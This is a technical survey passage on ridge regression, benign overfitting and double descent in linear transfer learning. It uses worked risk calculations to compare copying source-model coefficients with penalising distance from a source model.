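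A Bayesian argument explains why. If the noise is Gaussian and the coefficients are independent Gaussian draws with variance r²/p, the ridge estimate with the best penalty is the posterior mean, which has the lowest average risk of any method. Someone with extra examples could always ignore them, so the average risk of this estimate cannot rise with more data.

With the 100 target examples alone, tuning the ridge penalty lowers the risk only from 4.37 to 4.32. Most of this risk is bias, and a penalty that shrinks towards zero cannot supply the missing coefficients. A fair test of a transfer method in the worked example is therefore whether it beats 4.32, the risk of tuned ridge without source data.

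Tuning the ridge penalty also changes the best number of features. With missing features and a = 2, tuned ridge does best near γ = 1, with a risk of about 3.24, compared with 4.09 for the best interpolator. Hastie and colleagues point out that an analyst who tunes the penalty should therefore choose a number of features near the interpolation threshold, where unpenalised least squares has its highest risk.

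### Choosing the penalty from data

The formula for λ* requires the SNR, which an analyst seldom knows. Leave-one-out cross-validation can choose the penalty without it. The method refits the model n times, leaving out a different example each time, and averages the squared errors on the omitted examples. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic features and random coefficients, the penalty that minimises this average gives the same limiting risk as λ*. The proof covers searches over a range of positive penalties.

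Leave-one-out cross-validation does not require n refits. For ridge, the error on an omitted example equals its training error in the fit to all the data, divided by a known factor. For the interpolator, the training errors and the factors are all zero, so Hastie and colleagues derive a replacement formula. With M = (XXᵀ)⁻¹, the error on example i after leaving it out is (My)ᵢ/Mᵢᵢ.

Han and Xu show that, for most coefficient vectors, the ridge penalty selected by cross-validation comes close to minimising the error in the coefficients and the error at the training inputs, as well as the prediction error. This penalty also gives the shortest valid confidence intervals for the coefficients under a standard method of correcting ridge estimates for bias. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) studies generalized cross-validation, which takes less computation,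 in models with missing structure.

Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, instead compute the penalty by solving an equation through repeated substitution. The equation sets the best penalty equal to the noise variance times a ratio that depends on how the coefficients line up with the training inputs. If the signal is equally strong in every direction, it reduces to nλ = pσ²/r², the same rule as λ*. In simulations with more features than examples, the method needs two preliminary ridge fits, and at high noise and high γ it beats an estimate of λ* based on the SNR. However, the equation minimises the error at the training inputs, which does not count the signal in directions the training inputs do not cover. The ratio is also always positive, so the method cannot return a negative penalty.

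### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Negative penalties matter in practice. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, predicted ten clinical measurements for 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes in the liver. With 50 randomly chosen genes, ridge regression clearly needed a positive penalty. With all the genes, cross-validated error was lowest at the smallest penalty tried for five of the ten measurements, and close to its lowest with almost no penalty for four others. Kobak and colleagues report the same effect in other genomic datasets.

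They reproduced it in a simulation with 64 examples and up to 1,000 weakly correlated features. All the features had equal coefficients, so the signal lay entirely in the one strong direction. Once the model had more than about 600 features, the best penalty was negative. With 1,000 features it was −150 in total, or about −2.3 after division by n. A negative penalty lengthens the coefficient vector. The ridge formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y still makes sense as long as −nλ is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ.

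Kobak and colleagues explain the result with a short theorem. Adding q columns of random numbers, each with variance c/q, to any regression makes the minimum-norm interpolator's coefficients on the original columns tend to the ridge estimate with total penalty c as q grows. This happens because the random columns add a matrix to XXᵀ that tends to c·I by the law of large numbers. In the simulation, the 999 weak directions each had variance 1, so together they contributed a penalty of about 999. This was too much shrinkage for the strong direction, and the explicit penalty of −150 reduced it.

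Earlier theory had found that the best penalty was always positive, but it assumed isotropic features or coefficients pointing in a random direction. Wu and Xu worked out how the sign depends on the relation between the coefficients and the covariance. The variance always falls as λ rises, so noise favours a positive penalty. The effect of λ on the bias depends on where the signal lies:

- If the coefficients tend to be larger in stronger directions, any positive penalty increases the bias, and the best penalty is negative when the noise is low enough.
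- If they tend to be smaller in stronger directions, the best penalty is positive even without noise.
- If their size is unrelated to the strength of the direction, the best penalty is σ² divided by the average squared coefficient, up to scaling, and never negative.

With fewer features than examples, the best penalty is never negative, because the data impose no implicit penalty to undo.

In the example with 20 strong directions, the best explicit penalty can be positive or negative. If all the signal is in the strong directions, the best penalty for 100 examples and 600 features is about 2.4, which lowers the risk from 0.46 to 0.40. With another 1,000 weak directions of variance 1, the implicit penalty τ rises from 6.06 to 17.5, which is too much. The best explicit penalty is then about −4, which lowers the risk from 0.58 to 0.53. Simulations in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear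 regression models* (2024) show the same pattern. For features with added noise, the paper's theory gives the best explicit penalty as the penalty that the informative features need minus the implicit penalty from the noise.

Wu and Xu also let the penalty differ between directions. The best choice is to penalise each direction in inverse proportion to its average squared coefficient, whatever the noise level. This beats ordinary ridge, but it requires knowing in advance how the signal is spread across directions, which Wu and Xu note can seldom be learned directly from the training data.

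### Benign overfitting

The risk formulas give the risk for each covariance matrix. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked more generally which covariance matrices allow the interpolator to fit all the noise and still have a risk close to zero. They call this benign overfitting.

The answer depends on the weak directions. If the eigenvalues are ordered from largest to smallest, the first k belong to the strong directions and the rest, which sum to T, belong to the weak ones. When there are many weak directions and none dominates, their contribution to XXᵀ is close to T·I, as in the theorem of Kobak and colleagues. The interpolator then behaves like ridge regression on the k strong directions, and noise adds error in two places.

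In the strong directions, the model estimates k coefficients from n examples, which adds about σ²k/n to the risk, as in ordinary least squares. The model uses the weak directions to fit the rest of the noise. The error in the coefficient along weak direction i is about Σⱼ xⱼᵢεⱼ/T, where xⱼᵢ is the component of input j in that direction. This error has variance nsᵢσ²/T² and adds sᵢ times that variance to the risk. Together, the weak directions add σ²n·Σsᵢ²/T².

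Bartlett and colleagues express these quantities through two effective ranks, which count how many weak directions there are after allowing for their unequal sizes:

- r_k = T/s_{k+1}, the total weak variance divided by the largest weak eigenvalue,
- R_k = T²/Σsᵢ², with the sum over the weak directions.

If the m weak directions have equal variance, both ranks are m. If the variances are unequal, both ranks are below m. In either case, R_k lies between r_k and r_k².

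Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the noise costs the interpolator between one constant and another times

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

Interpolating noise therefore adds almost nothing to the risk only when the number of strong directions, k*, is small compared with n and the effective rank R of the weak ones is large compared with n. The second condition requires many more parameters than examples. If k* is at least some fixed fraction of n, the risk stays above a constant multiple of σ².

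Low risk also requires the interpolator to recover the signal. For this, Bartlett and colleagues require r₀/n to be small, where r₀ is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. Isotropic features do not meet this condition. In the worked example, with 100 target examples, r₀/n is 6 and nearly all of the interpolator's risk is bias.

With the 20 strong directions, r₀/n falls to 0.32. The weak directions have an effective rank of 580, so the noise formula gives 20/100 + 100/580 = 0.37, close to the exact variance of 0.38. The theorem does not specify its constants, so it does not guarantee such close agreement. This example is still far from benign in the strict sense, which requires r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all to go to zero as n grows.

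Few covariance matrices meet this definition if there are infinitely many features and their covariance stays fixed. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/(k^α·ln^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1, where the eigenvalues shrink just fast enough to have a finite sum. Many more covariance matrices qualify if the number of features is large but finite. For example, if the eigenvalues fall exponentially and every feature also carries a little independent noise, overfitting is benign when p is much larger than n and the total variance of the added noise is much smaller than n, but not exponentially small.

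### Later refinements

The noise bounds of Bartlett and colleagues match up to constants, but their bound on the signal error is much cruder. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, derived a sharper one, which in the notation used here is

Σ sᵢβᵢ² over the weak directions + ((nλ + T)/n)² · Σ βᵢ²/sᵢ over the strong ones,

up to constants. The interpolator essentially fails to learn the signal in the weak directions, so all of it counts as error. In the strong directions the error grows with the square of the total penalty, explicit plus implicit. With the 20 strong directions and no explicit penalty, the bound without its constants gives 0.07 if all the signal is strong and 5 if it is all weak, against exact biases of 0.08 and 5.08.

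The results also cover ridge regression with any positive penalty and some negative ones. When the sum of the weak eigenvalues is too small, the model needs a positive penalty. When the sum is large compared with n times the largest weak eigenvalue, a small positive penalty changes little. When the ratio of these two quantities is extremely large, a negative penalty can reduce the bias without adding much variance. Tsigler and Bartlett also drop the assumption that the inputs have independent components after a rotation. That assumption excluded many kernel methods, where the features are fixed nonlinear functions of a few inputs.

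Han and Xu criticise this line of work for finding only sufficient conditions under which the weak directions resemble a ridge penalty, and for giving risk bounds with unspecified constants. Their equation Σ wᵢ = n gives the exact implicit penalty in the limit, but their results assume that n and p are of similar size. Strict benign overfitting needs p much larger than n, so the two approaches cover different cases.

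Other papers measure the size of the coefficient vector with a norm other than the Euclidean one. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives conditions for benign overfitting with an arbitrary norm. These conditions require both effective ranks of the weak part to be large, whereas for the Euclidean norm a large R guarantees a large r. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to non-Gaussian features and finds that benign overfitting can depend strongly on whether the features are Gaussian, even for the well-studied interpolator that minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients.

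## Copying some of the source model's parameters, 2020

A ridge penalty cannot supply the coefficients that the target data leave undetermined, but a source model can provide estimates of them. Engineers often do something similar with neural networks. They copy some layers from a network trained on another task, freeze them, and train the rest on the new task. Dar and Baraniuk worked out how the linear version of this procedure affects the target risk. When they posted the first version of their paper in June 2020, they knew of no earlier work on double descent in transfer learning.

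### Free, copied and zeroed coefficients

The source model is the minimum-norm fit to the n_S source examples. It may use only s of the p features, with the other coefficients fixed at zero. The target model then sorts its p coefficients into three groups:

- f free coefficients, which it trains on the target data,
- c copied coefficients, which it freezes at the source model's values,
- the remaining p − f − c coefficients, which it sets to zero, so that it ignores those features.

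The method can copy only coefficients that were trained in the source model. To train the free coefficients, it subtracts the copied coefficients' predictions from the target outputs, then takes the shortest of the vectors that best fit the remainder.

Dar and Baraniuk relate the source coefficients β_S to the target coefficients β_T by β_S = Hβ_T + η, where H is a fixed p × p matrix and η has independent Gaussian entries with variance σ_η². If H is the identity and σ_η² is zero, the tasks are identical. Other choices of H can double every coefficient or replace each one by the average of its neighbours. The learner knows neither H nor the true coefficients. The features are isotropic Gaussian in both tasks.

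### Errors in the copied coefficients act as noise

After the subtraction, each target output is the sum of the free features' contribution, the ordinary noise with variance σ², the ignored features' contribution, and the errors in the copied coefficients, each multiplied by its feature. Since the features are independent Gaussians, the free features cannot explain the last two terms, which behave exactly like additional noise.

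Split ‖β_T‖² into r_f², r_c² and r_0², the parts carried by the free, copied and zeroed coefficients. Let E be the expected squared error of the copied coefficients, measured against the target's true ones. The free coefficients then face a regression with f features, n_T examples and noise variance

N = σ² + r_0² + E.

The risk formula for a single task applies to this smaller regression. Adding the errors in the copied and zeroed groups gives Dar and Baraniuk's main theorem. With the irreducible noise removed, the target risk is

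- N(n_T − 1)/(n_T − f − 1) − σ² when f ≤ n_T − 2,
- N(f − 1)/(f − n_T − 1) + r_f²(1 − n_T/f) − σ² when f ≥ n_T + 2,

and it is infinite when f is within one of n_T. The theorem is exact for any number of features and examples.

The term r_f²(1 − n_T/f) is the bias, from the part of the free coefficients that the target data do not determine. Everything else enters through N. An error in a copied coefficient therefore adds more than its own size to the risk, because the free coefficients also fit it as if it were noise. With twice as many free coefficients as target examples, each unit of copying error adds about two units of risk. This multiplier grows without limit as f approaches n_T, and it equals 1 when there are no free coefficients.

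### The source model's shrinkage and the second peak

The copying error E has a bias and a variance of its own, this time averaged over the source inputs as well as the noise. The bias comes from shrinkage. Like any minimum-norm interpolator of isotropic features, an overparameterised source model shrinks its coefficients, on average to n_S/s of their true size. In the worked example it halves them. The bias of the copied coefficients is the sum of

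((n_S/s)(Hβ_T)_j − (β_T)_j)²

over the copied positions j. If the source model has no more coefficients than examples, the shrinkage factor is 1 and only H can cause bias.

The variance also depends on the features that the source model left out, because their contribution acts as noise in the source data. Let M be the source noise variance plus the squared length of the true source coefficients on those features, averaged over η. For s ≤ n_S − 2, the variance is

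c(σ_η² + M/(n_S − s − 1)).

For s ≥ n_S + 2, it is

(n_S/s)·[cσ_η² + cM/(s − n_S − 1) + L].

The extra term L arises because too few examples cannot fully separate one coefficient from another, so part of each true coefficient leaks into the estimates of the others. If u² and v² are the squared lengths of Hβ_T on the copied features and on the features that the source model trained but the target did not copy, then

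L = [(s − n_S)c(u² + v²) − (1 − n_S/s)u²]/(s² − 1).

The denominators show why the target risk has two peaks. One is at f = n_T, the target model's interpolation threshold. The other is at s = n_S, the source model's threshold, where the source coefficients vary wildly and the target model copies some of them. Plotted against s and f, the risk has a ridge along each threshold, which Dar and Baraniuk call a two-dimensional double descent. Without copying, the second peak disappears because the source model no longer affects the target model.

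The number of copied coefficients, c, restricts which parts of this surface are possible. The source model must have trained at least c coefficients, and the target model can have at most p − c free ones, so copying more limits how far the target model can go past its own threshold.

### Copying all, some or none in the worked example

Suppose first that there is no model shift, the source model trains all 600 coefficients, and the target model copies a random subset and trains the rest. Each coefficient is equally likely to be copied, so E is on average c/600 of the source model's risk of 3.50. In the large-size limit used for the earlier tables, the theorem gives the following.

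| Copied c | Free f | Copying error E | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 4.37 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.58 | 4.31 |
| 200 | 400 | 1.17 | 4.39 |
| 300 | 300 | 1.75 | 4.79 |
| 400 | 200 | 2.33 | 6.50 |
| 500 | 100 | 2.92 | unbounded |
| 550 | 50 | 3.21 | 7.42 |
| 600 | 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

Copying all of the source model's parameters gives a risk of 3.50 and makes no use of the target data. Copying a random half and training the other half gives 4.79 (4.80 by the exact formula), which is worse than ignoring the source, even though the two tasks are identical.

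The failure comes from the free half. Its signal is 2.5, but the copying error raises its noise variance from 1 to 2.75, so its SNR is about 0.91, too low for an interpolator to beat predicting zero. Training the free half leaves an error of 3.04 there, whereas setting it to zero would leave 2.5. The copied half has an error of 1.75 either way, so setting the free half to zero would lower the target risk to 4.25.

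Copying 100 coefficients helps slightly. The gain of 0.05 is about what a tuned ridge penalty achieves without any source data.

Model shift makes matters worse, though less than its size suggests. Copying everything gives a risk of

‖β_T‖²(1 − n_S/p) + (n_S/p)‖δ‖² + σ²n_S/(p − n_S).

The source model learns only half of the shift, just as it learns only half of the signal. When ‖δ‖² = 0.5 (an SSR of 0.1), the shift raises the risk of copying every parameter from 3.50 to 3.75, and copying a random half gives a risk of 4.98. Copying every parameter still gives a lower risk than using the target data alone until ‖δ‖² reaches about 1.73 (an SSR of about 0.35).

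The source model's own threshold can increase the risk more than this shift does. If the source model trained only 400 randomly chosen features, and the target model copied all 400 and set the rest to zero, the risk would be about 10.5, twice the null risk.

### The experiments

Dar and Baraniuk tested the formulas on simulated tasks with 120 features, 20 target examples and 50 source examples. The target coefficients had a squared length of 120, and the noise variance was 6 in the target task and 3 in the source task. They trained all 120 coefficients of the source model, then copied 0, 16, 32 or 48 randomly chosen ones into the target model and varied the number of free coefficients. The test error, averaged over 250 runs, matched the theory closely and peaked at 20 free coefficients.

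The effect of copying depended on H. When H was the identity, copying more coefficients instead of zeroing them lowered the error for every number of free coefficients except near the peak. When H averaged each coefficient with its neighbours in a window of 19, copying still helped, but less. With a window of 45 it made no difference, and when H replaced every coefficient with the overall average, copying more raised the error. Increasing σ_η² had a similar effect, with copying first helping less, then making no difference, then raising the error.

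Dar and Baraniuk loosely call the tasks "unrelated" when copying is neutral. Copying is neutral when its error equals the signal lost by setting the same parameters to zero. If the source coefficients had nothing to do with the target's, the copied values would be pure noise, and copying would do harm.

In one moderately related case, with σ_η² = 0.2 and a window of 5, a target model with 70 free and 48 copied coefficients reached the same error as one with 112 free coefficients and none copied. Dar and Baraniuk say that copying makes up for a shortage of free parameters here. By the theorem, the risk of the model with none copied is about 103, compared with a null risk of 120, so neither model predicts well.

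This comparison also implies a limit on how much copying can help a model that already uses every feature. With the same σ_η² of 0.2 and H equal to the identity, the theorem gives a risk of about 101 if the target model trains all 120 coefficients, 100 if it copies 48 and trains the other 72, and 82 if it copies all 120. As in the worked example, copying all of the source model reduces the risk much more than copying part of it.

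The results so far are averages over random choices of which coefficients to copy. For one fixed choice, the outcome also depends on how the signal is spread across features. Dar and Baraniuk compared coefficients that increase steadily from the first feature to the last with sparse ones, of which only 30 of 120 were nonzero. When H averaged over 11 neighbours, copying kept its benefit for the steadily increasing coefficients, which averaging hardly changes, but lost most of it for the sparse ones, which averaging spreads over their neighbours. When H took differences between neighbouring coefficients, copying became harmful for the steadily increasing coefficients but could still help for the sparse ones.

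With sparse coefficients, the best number of coefficients to copy also changed as the target model gained free ones. Someone who does not know how the tasks are related would have to find a good configuration by trial and error. Dar and Baraniuk compare this to deep networks, where other researchers had found that successful transfer requires delicate engineering.

Results on individual datasets vary around these averages, but less as the problem grows. In the final version of Dar and Baraniuk's paper, the spread between runs narrowed when they made every dimension three and then five times larger. The largest problem had 600 features, 100 target examples and 250 source examples, nearly the sizes in the worked example.

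### When copying beats zeroing

Copying a group of coefficients is better than setting them to zero exactly when

E < r_c².

Copying coefficients beats setting them to zero only if the copied values are closer to the target's true coefficients than zero is. This condition doesn't depend on the number of target examples or free coefficients, which affect only the size of the gain or loss, through the multiplier. In the worked example, copying a random coefficient beats zeroing it as long as the SSR is below 0.6.

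In simulations with 80 features and 50 source examples, copying a random coefficient helped most when the source model was highly overparameterised and σ_η² was small. Surprisingly, if the source model had fewer coefficients than examples, copying could work better when the source task was less like the target.

For example, suppose the source model trains only 10 of the 80 features, σ_η² is zero, and the average squared target coefficient is 1. If the tasks are identical, the 70 omitted features add so much noise to the source data that a copied coefficient has an expected squared error of 1.85, compared with 1 for setting it to zero. If the source coefficients are half the size of the target's, copying adds an average squared bias of 0.25, but the omitted features contribute only a quarter as much noise, so the total error falls to 0.75. The less similar source task gives a lower error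 only because its coefficients are easier to estimate.

### When copying beats training

Copying c coefficients also has to compete with training them on the target data. If both models would have fewer free coefficients than target examples, copying wins when

E < c(σ² + r_0²)/(n_T − f − c − 1).

The right-hand side grows without limit as f + c approaches n_T, because training the c coefficients instead of copying them would push the target model towards its threshold. Copying can then beat training even when the source is badly matched, as it did in an experiment where H multiplied every target coefficient by five. But copying can beat training and still do worse than the null model. With 20 target examples and no noise in η, the theorem gives a risk of about 2,050 for training 18 coefficients and about 320 for copying 9 of them and training the other 9, compared with a null risk of 120.

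The comparison changes if the target model is overparameterised in both cases. Copying then wins when

E(f − 1)/(f − n_T − 1) < r_c²(1 − n_T/(f + c)) + r_f²·n_Tc/(f(f + c)) − (σ² + r_0²)·n_Tc/((f + c − n_T − 1)(f − n_T − 1)).

The left-hand side is the copying error, including the noise it adds to the fit. The first term on the right is the signal in the copied coefficients that training would have missed. The second is a further gain, because with fewer free coefficients, training recovers a larger share of each one from the target data. The last term is a loss, because the target model is now closer to its interpolation threshold and fits the remaining noise with larger coefficients.

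For the random half in the worked example, the left-hand side is 2.63 and the right-hand side is 2.08 + 0.42 − 0.30 = 2.20, so copying raises the risk from 4.37 to 4.79. Without the multiplier of 1.5 on the copying error, the left-hand side would be 1.75 and copying would lower the risk.

Adding free features reduces the multiplier. In Dar and Baraniuk's simulations, as the overparameterised target model gained free features, copying a given number of coefficients improved relative to training them, but it performed better than training only when the tasks were sufficiently related.

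In the third, intermediate case, the target model has fewer free coefficients than examples but would have more if it also trained the copied group. Copying then becomes less advantageous as f approaches n_T, because the copying model moves towards the peak while the model that trains both groups moves away from it.

### Why the best source can be an amplified target

Dar and Baraniuk prove that an identical source task is often not the best one to copy from when the source model is overparameterised. They let H be diagonal, so that each source coefficient is the target coefficient times a factor λ_j, plus noise, and find the factors that minimise the copying error E.

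If the source model has fewer coefficients than examples, the best factor for the copied coefficients is 1. If s ≥ n_S + 2, it is

λ = (s² − 1)/(n_Ss − 1 + c(s − n_S)).

When the target copies 8 coefficients from a source model with 120 coefficients and 50 examples, the best source task has true coefficients in those positions about 2.2 times the target's (14,399/6,559). The source model shrinks its coefficients to 50/120 of their true size on average, so a factor of 2.4 would cancel the shrinkage completely. The best factor is lower because larger coefficients also increase the variance of the estimates. The best source task has zeros in every position that the target does not copy, since nonzero true coefficients there would add error to the copied estimates.

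If the target copies all of the source model's parameters, the best λ is 1, so amplification no longer helps. Let P be the projection onto the span of the source inputs. Without noise, the source model is λPβ_T, and its error is the sum of two perpendicular parts, (λ − 1)Pβ_T and −(I − P)β_T. The first part vanishes when λ = 1. The second comes from directions outside the span of the source inputs and does not depend on λ. When the target copies only a few parameters, the two parts are no longer perpendicular within the copied positions, so an excess in the first can offset a shortfall in the second.

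The benefit from amplification alone can be small. In the worked example, when a random half of the coefficients is copied, the best amplification factor is 4/3. The best source task would lower the copying error from 1.75 to 1.33 and the target risk from 4.79 to 4.17. Setting the uncopied source coefficients to zero accounts for three quarters of that gain, and amplifying the copied ones accounts for the rest.

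In a simulation with 120 features, Dar and Baraniuk copied the first 8 coefficients from the source model. They varied the factor shared by those 8 and kept the factor for the other 112 at 0.1. Copying the coefficients worked better than setting them to zero over a range of factors, and this range widened as the source model had more parameters. Raising σ_η² from 0.2 to 1 narrowed the range, and copying from a source model with fewer coefficients than examples then didn't help at any factor.

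A learner cannot choose a source task by its true coefficients, so the theorem is mainly a warning that the closeness of two tasks is a poor guide to how useful an overparameterised source model will be. However, a learner can correct the shrinkage in the trained source model, as Boharon and Dar later did.

### Other ways of fitting the two models

Dar and Baraniuk also tried ridge regression for both the source model and the free part of the target model. The best total penalty on the free coefficients is fN/r_f². This is the single-task rule with the enlarged noise N in place of σ², so a worse source model requires a stronger penalty. With 240 features, 40 target examples and 100 source examples, nearly optimal penalties removed the peak, but poorly chosen ones removed only part of it. For coefficients that rise steadily across the features, ridge did best at almost every number of free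 coefficients, but the minimum-norm fit matched it when the model used nearly all the features.

Interpolators that minimise the sum of the absolute coefficients, which favours solutions with many zeros, also showed double descent. They did worse than the minimum-norm fit when the true coefficients rose steadily, but could beat both the minimum-norm fit and ridge when the true coefficients were sparse and the model was highly overparameterised.

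In the worked example, copying a random half of the source model's parameters gives a risk of 4.79. An optimal ridge penalty on the target model's 300 free coefficients lowers this to 3.89, and using a tuned penalty for the source model too lowers it to 3.68. Both are below the 4.32 from tuned ridge without source data. But copying the whole ridge source model gives 3.11, so fitting the free coefficients to the target examples still increases the risk.

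Freezing the copied coefficients causes this waste, because the target data cannot correct them and the source model has no influence on the free ones. A year later, Dar and colleagues analysed a distance penalty that lets both the source model and the target data influence every coefficient.

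## Penalising distance from the source model, 2021

Penalising distance from an earlier model predates the 2021 analysis by Dar and colleagues. According to *Guiding adaptive shrinkage by co-data to improve regression-based prediction and feature selection* (2024), in 2013 Boonstra and colleagues discussed "targeted ridge shrinkage", which shrinks coefficients towards those from a similar prediction problem instead of towards zero. Dar and colleagues worked out the risk of this approach when both the source and target models can be overparameterised.

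### The estimator

As in the copying analysis, the source model β̂_S is a minimum-norm fit, and the true source coefficients are β_S = Hβ_T + η. The target model minimises

‖y_T − X_T b‖² + n_T α‖H̃b − β̂_S‖²,

where α > 0 sets the strength of the penalty and H̃ is the learner's substitute for H. The penalty compares the source model with H̃b because β̂_S estimates Hβ_T, not β_T. If H̃ is invertible, the solution is

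(X_TᵀX_T + n_T αH̃ᵀH̃)⁻¹(X_Tᵀy_T + n_T αH̃ᵀβ̂_S).

The first version of the paper assumed that the learner knows H. The final version, which Dar and colleagues published in 2024, also covers learners who do not know H and use the identity matrix instead.

The simplest case has isotropic features and a known H that is a rotation. A rotation might connect two descriptions of the same signal, such as its values over time and its frequencies. Rotations preserve length, so ‖Hb − β̂_S‖ equals ‖b − Hᵀβ̂_S‖, and the learner can rotate the source model back and penalise the ordinary distance from it. Here β̂_S now denotes the source model after this rotation, and δ denotes the remaining model shift. In the worked example H is the identity, so no correction is needed.

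Everything the target model inherits from the source then depends on one number, E, the expected squared distance between β̂_S and β_T. This is also the risk of copying the whole source model. With σ_S² for the source noise variance, it is

- ‖δ‖² + σ_S²p/(n_S − p − 1) when p ≤ n_S − 2,
- (1 − n_S/p)‖β_T‖² + (n_S/p)(‖δ‖² + σ_S²p/(p − n_S − 1)) when p ≥ n_S + 2.

In the worked example, E is 3.50 without model shift and 3.75 at an SSR of 0.1.

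### The best penalty

To find the best α, consider one eigenvector of X_TᵀX_T at a time. Its eigenvalue λ measures how much the target data reveal about the coefficients in that direction. The target noise contributes λσ² to the squared error before scaling, and the source model's error, which averages E/p per direction, contributes (n_T α)²E/p. The expected squared error of the fit in that direction is

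(λσ² + (n_T α)²E/p) / (λ + n_T α)².

Its derivative with respect to α has the same sign as n_T αE/p − σ², whatever the value of λ. The same penalty is therefore best in every direction that the target data cover:

α* = σ²p/(n_T E) = γσ²/E, where γ = p/n_T.

At this penalty, the error in each direction simplifies to 1/(λ/σ² + p/E). The target data alone give an estimate with error variance σ²/λ, and the source model gives one with average squared error E/p. The fit averages these two estimates, weighting each by the reciprocal of its error.

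In the worked example without model shift, α* is 1.71, so n_T α* is about 171. The 100 directions that the target data cover have an average eigenvalue of about 600. In a direction with that eigenvalue, the fit gives the source model a weight of 171/771, or 22%, and the target data the rest. In the other 500 directions the eigenvalue is zero, and the fit uses the source model's coefficients unchanged.

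Adding up all the directions gives the risk, σ² times the expected trace of (X_TᵀX_T + n_T α*I)⁻¹. This is exact for any number of features and examples, provided p is not within one of n_S. For large problems it tends to

½[A + √(A² + 4σ²E)], with A = E(1 − 1/γ) − σ².

For the worked example, the formula gives a risk of 3.06 without model shift and 3.27 at an SSR of 0.1. Both are lower than 4.32, the risk of tuned ridge on the target data, and lower than E, the risk of copying the whole source model.

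Nearly all of the improvement over ridge comes from the 500 directions that the target data miss. They account for 2.92 of the total risk of 3.06, compared with 4.17 of 4.32 for ridge. The exact value of α matters little here, because it affects only the other 100 directions. Without model shift, the risk stays between 3.06 and 3.50 for every positive α.

The learner still has to choose α without knowing E. In most of their simulations, Boharon and Dar chose it with 1,000 extra target examples, which a learner with a small target dataset would not have. Cross-validation on the target data is the realistic alternative.

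### Ridge with a different starting guess

These are the formulas for tuned ridge regression, with E in place of ‖β_T‖², the squared length of the true coefficients. Ridge also pulls the fit towards a guess, but its guess is always zero, which has squared error ‖β_T‖².

Since the risk rises steadily with E, the distance penalty beats tuned ridge exactly when E < ‖β_T‖². In other words, it wins whenever copying the whole source model would beat predicting zero. Substituting the formulas for E turns this into the condition that Dar and colleagues give:

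‖δ‖² + σ_S²p/(|p − n_S| − 1) < ‖β_T‖².

The first term is the model shift, and the second is the damage from noise in the source data. The number of target examples does not appear, because it affects only the size of the gain or loss.

The analysis also omits the shrinkage of an overparameterised source model. Such a model has zero coefficients in directions that the source data do not cover, so penalising distance from it shrinks the estimate towards zero in those directions, as ridge does. Any difference between the two methods comes from the directions that the source data cover.

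In the worked example, the condition holds if the SSR is below 0.6. At an SSR of 1, E is 6.00 and the distance penalty gives a risk of 5.16, worse than both ridge and the null risk of 5. Tuning α cannot bring the risk below the null risk, because the source model's errors in the 500 missed directions add 5.00 at any α.

More source data do not always fix this. The factor p/(p − n_S − 1) is always above 1, so an overparameterised source model can help only if ‖δ‖² + σ_S² is below ‖β_T‖². In the worked example, this requires an SSR below 0.8. Boharon and Dar confirmed the limit in simulations that did not meet this condition, where a single overparameterised source model performed worse than ridge regression at every level of overparameterisation. Once there are enough source examples to leave the overparameterised regime, the method can help at an SSR up to 1, since E approaches ‖δ‖² as the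 source data grow.

### Beating the best estimator

Dar and colleagues assume Gaussian target coefficients of equal variance. Tuned ridge is optimal in this case, but the distance penalty beats it. This is possible because ridge is optimal only among estimators that use the target data alone, while the distance penalty also uses a source model fitted to other data.

### A peak at the source's threshold

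The peak at the target's threshold comes from directions where λ is tiny. With the distance penalty at its best strength, the error in any direction is at most E/p, however small λ is, so this peak disappears.

A new peak appears at p = n_S, where the source model has its own interpolation threshold and E becomes infinite. Tuning α does not remove this peak. In a direction that the target data miss, only the penalty determines the estimate, so the estimate matches the source model and the error is E/p for every positive α. As α approaches zero, the method turns into fine-tuning, not the minimum-norm interpolator.

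The worked example with no model shift shows the effect of changing the number of source examples. Tuned ridge on the target data gives 4.32 throughout.

| Source examples n_S | Copying the whole source model (E) | Distance penalty, best α |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.37 | 3.79 |
| 300 | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| 450 | 4.25 | 3.69 |
| 500 | 5.83 | 5.02 |
| 600 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 700 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| 800 | 3.00 | 2.64 |
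| 1,200 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Between about 480 and 720 source examples, the distance penalty gives a higher target risk than ignoring the source, even though the tasks are identical. With 500 source examples, discarding 200 of them before fitting the source model lowers the target risk from 5.02 to 3.06.

The new peak appears only when the target model is overparameterised. If n_T is larger than p, the target data cover every direction, and as α approaches zero the estimator approaches ordinary least squares on the target data, which does not depend on the source. A source model at its threshold then does little harm.

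### The experiments

Dar and colleagues tested the formulas with 64 target examples and 128 source examples, varying the number of features. For H they used the discrete cosine transform, a rotation that converts a signal into frequencies, and they averaged the errors over 150 runs. They set σ_η², the expected squared length of the model shift, to 0, 0.1 and 0.5. In each case, the tuned distance penalty had lower error than tuned ridge for every number of features except those near 128, where the inherited peak appeared. Its error had no peak at 64 features.

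They then swapped the sample sizes, giving the target 128 examples and the source 64. This put the source's threshold at half the target's. The target data cover every direction at that point, and the tuned method had no significant peak there.

In these experiments, errors were generally higher in the overparameterised regime than below the threshold, as in the isotropic single-task model. To find a case where more parameters help, Dar and colleagues introduced missing features, as Hastie and colleagues had done. Missing features add noise to the target outputs and also act as extra model shift, because they affect the source coefficients. When the missing share of the signal fell as (1 + p/n_T)^(−2.5), the lowest error could again lie in the overparameterised regime.

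The distance penalty also helps less as the source model becomes more overparameterised. With a fixed number of source examples, β̂_S shrinks towards zero as features are added, and a penalty on distance from zero is ordinary ridge. Boharon and Dar prove that the method converges to ridge in this limit if H̃ is a rotation. In their simulations with low noise and little shift, the error of a single-source model fell below that of ridge somewhat past the source's interpolation threshold, and the gap then narrowed.

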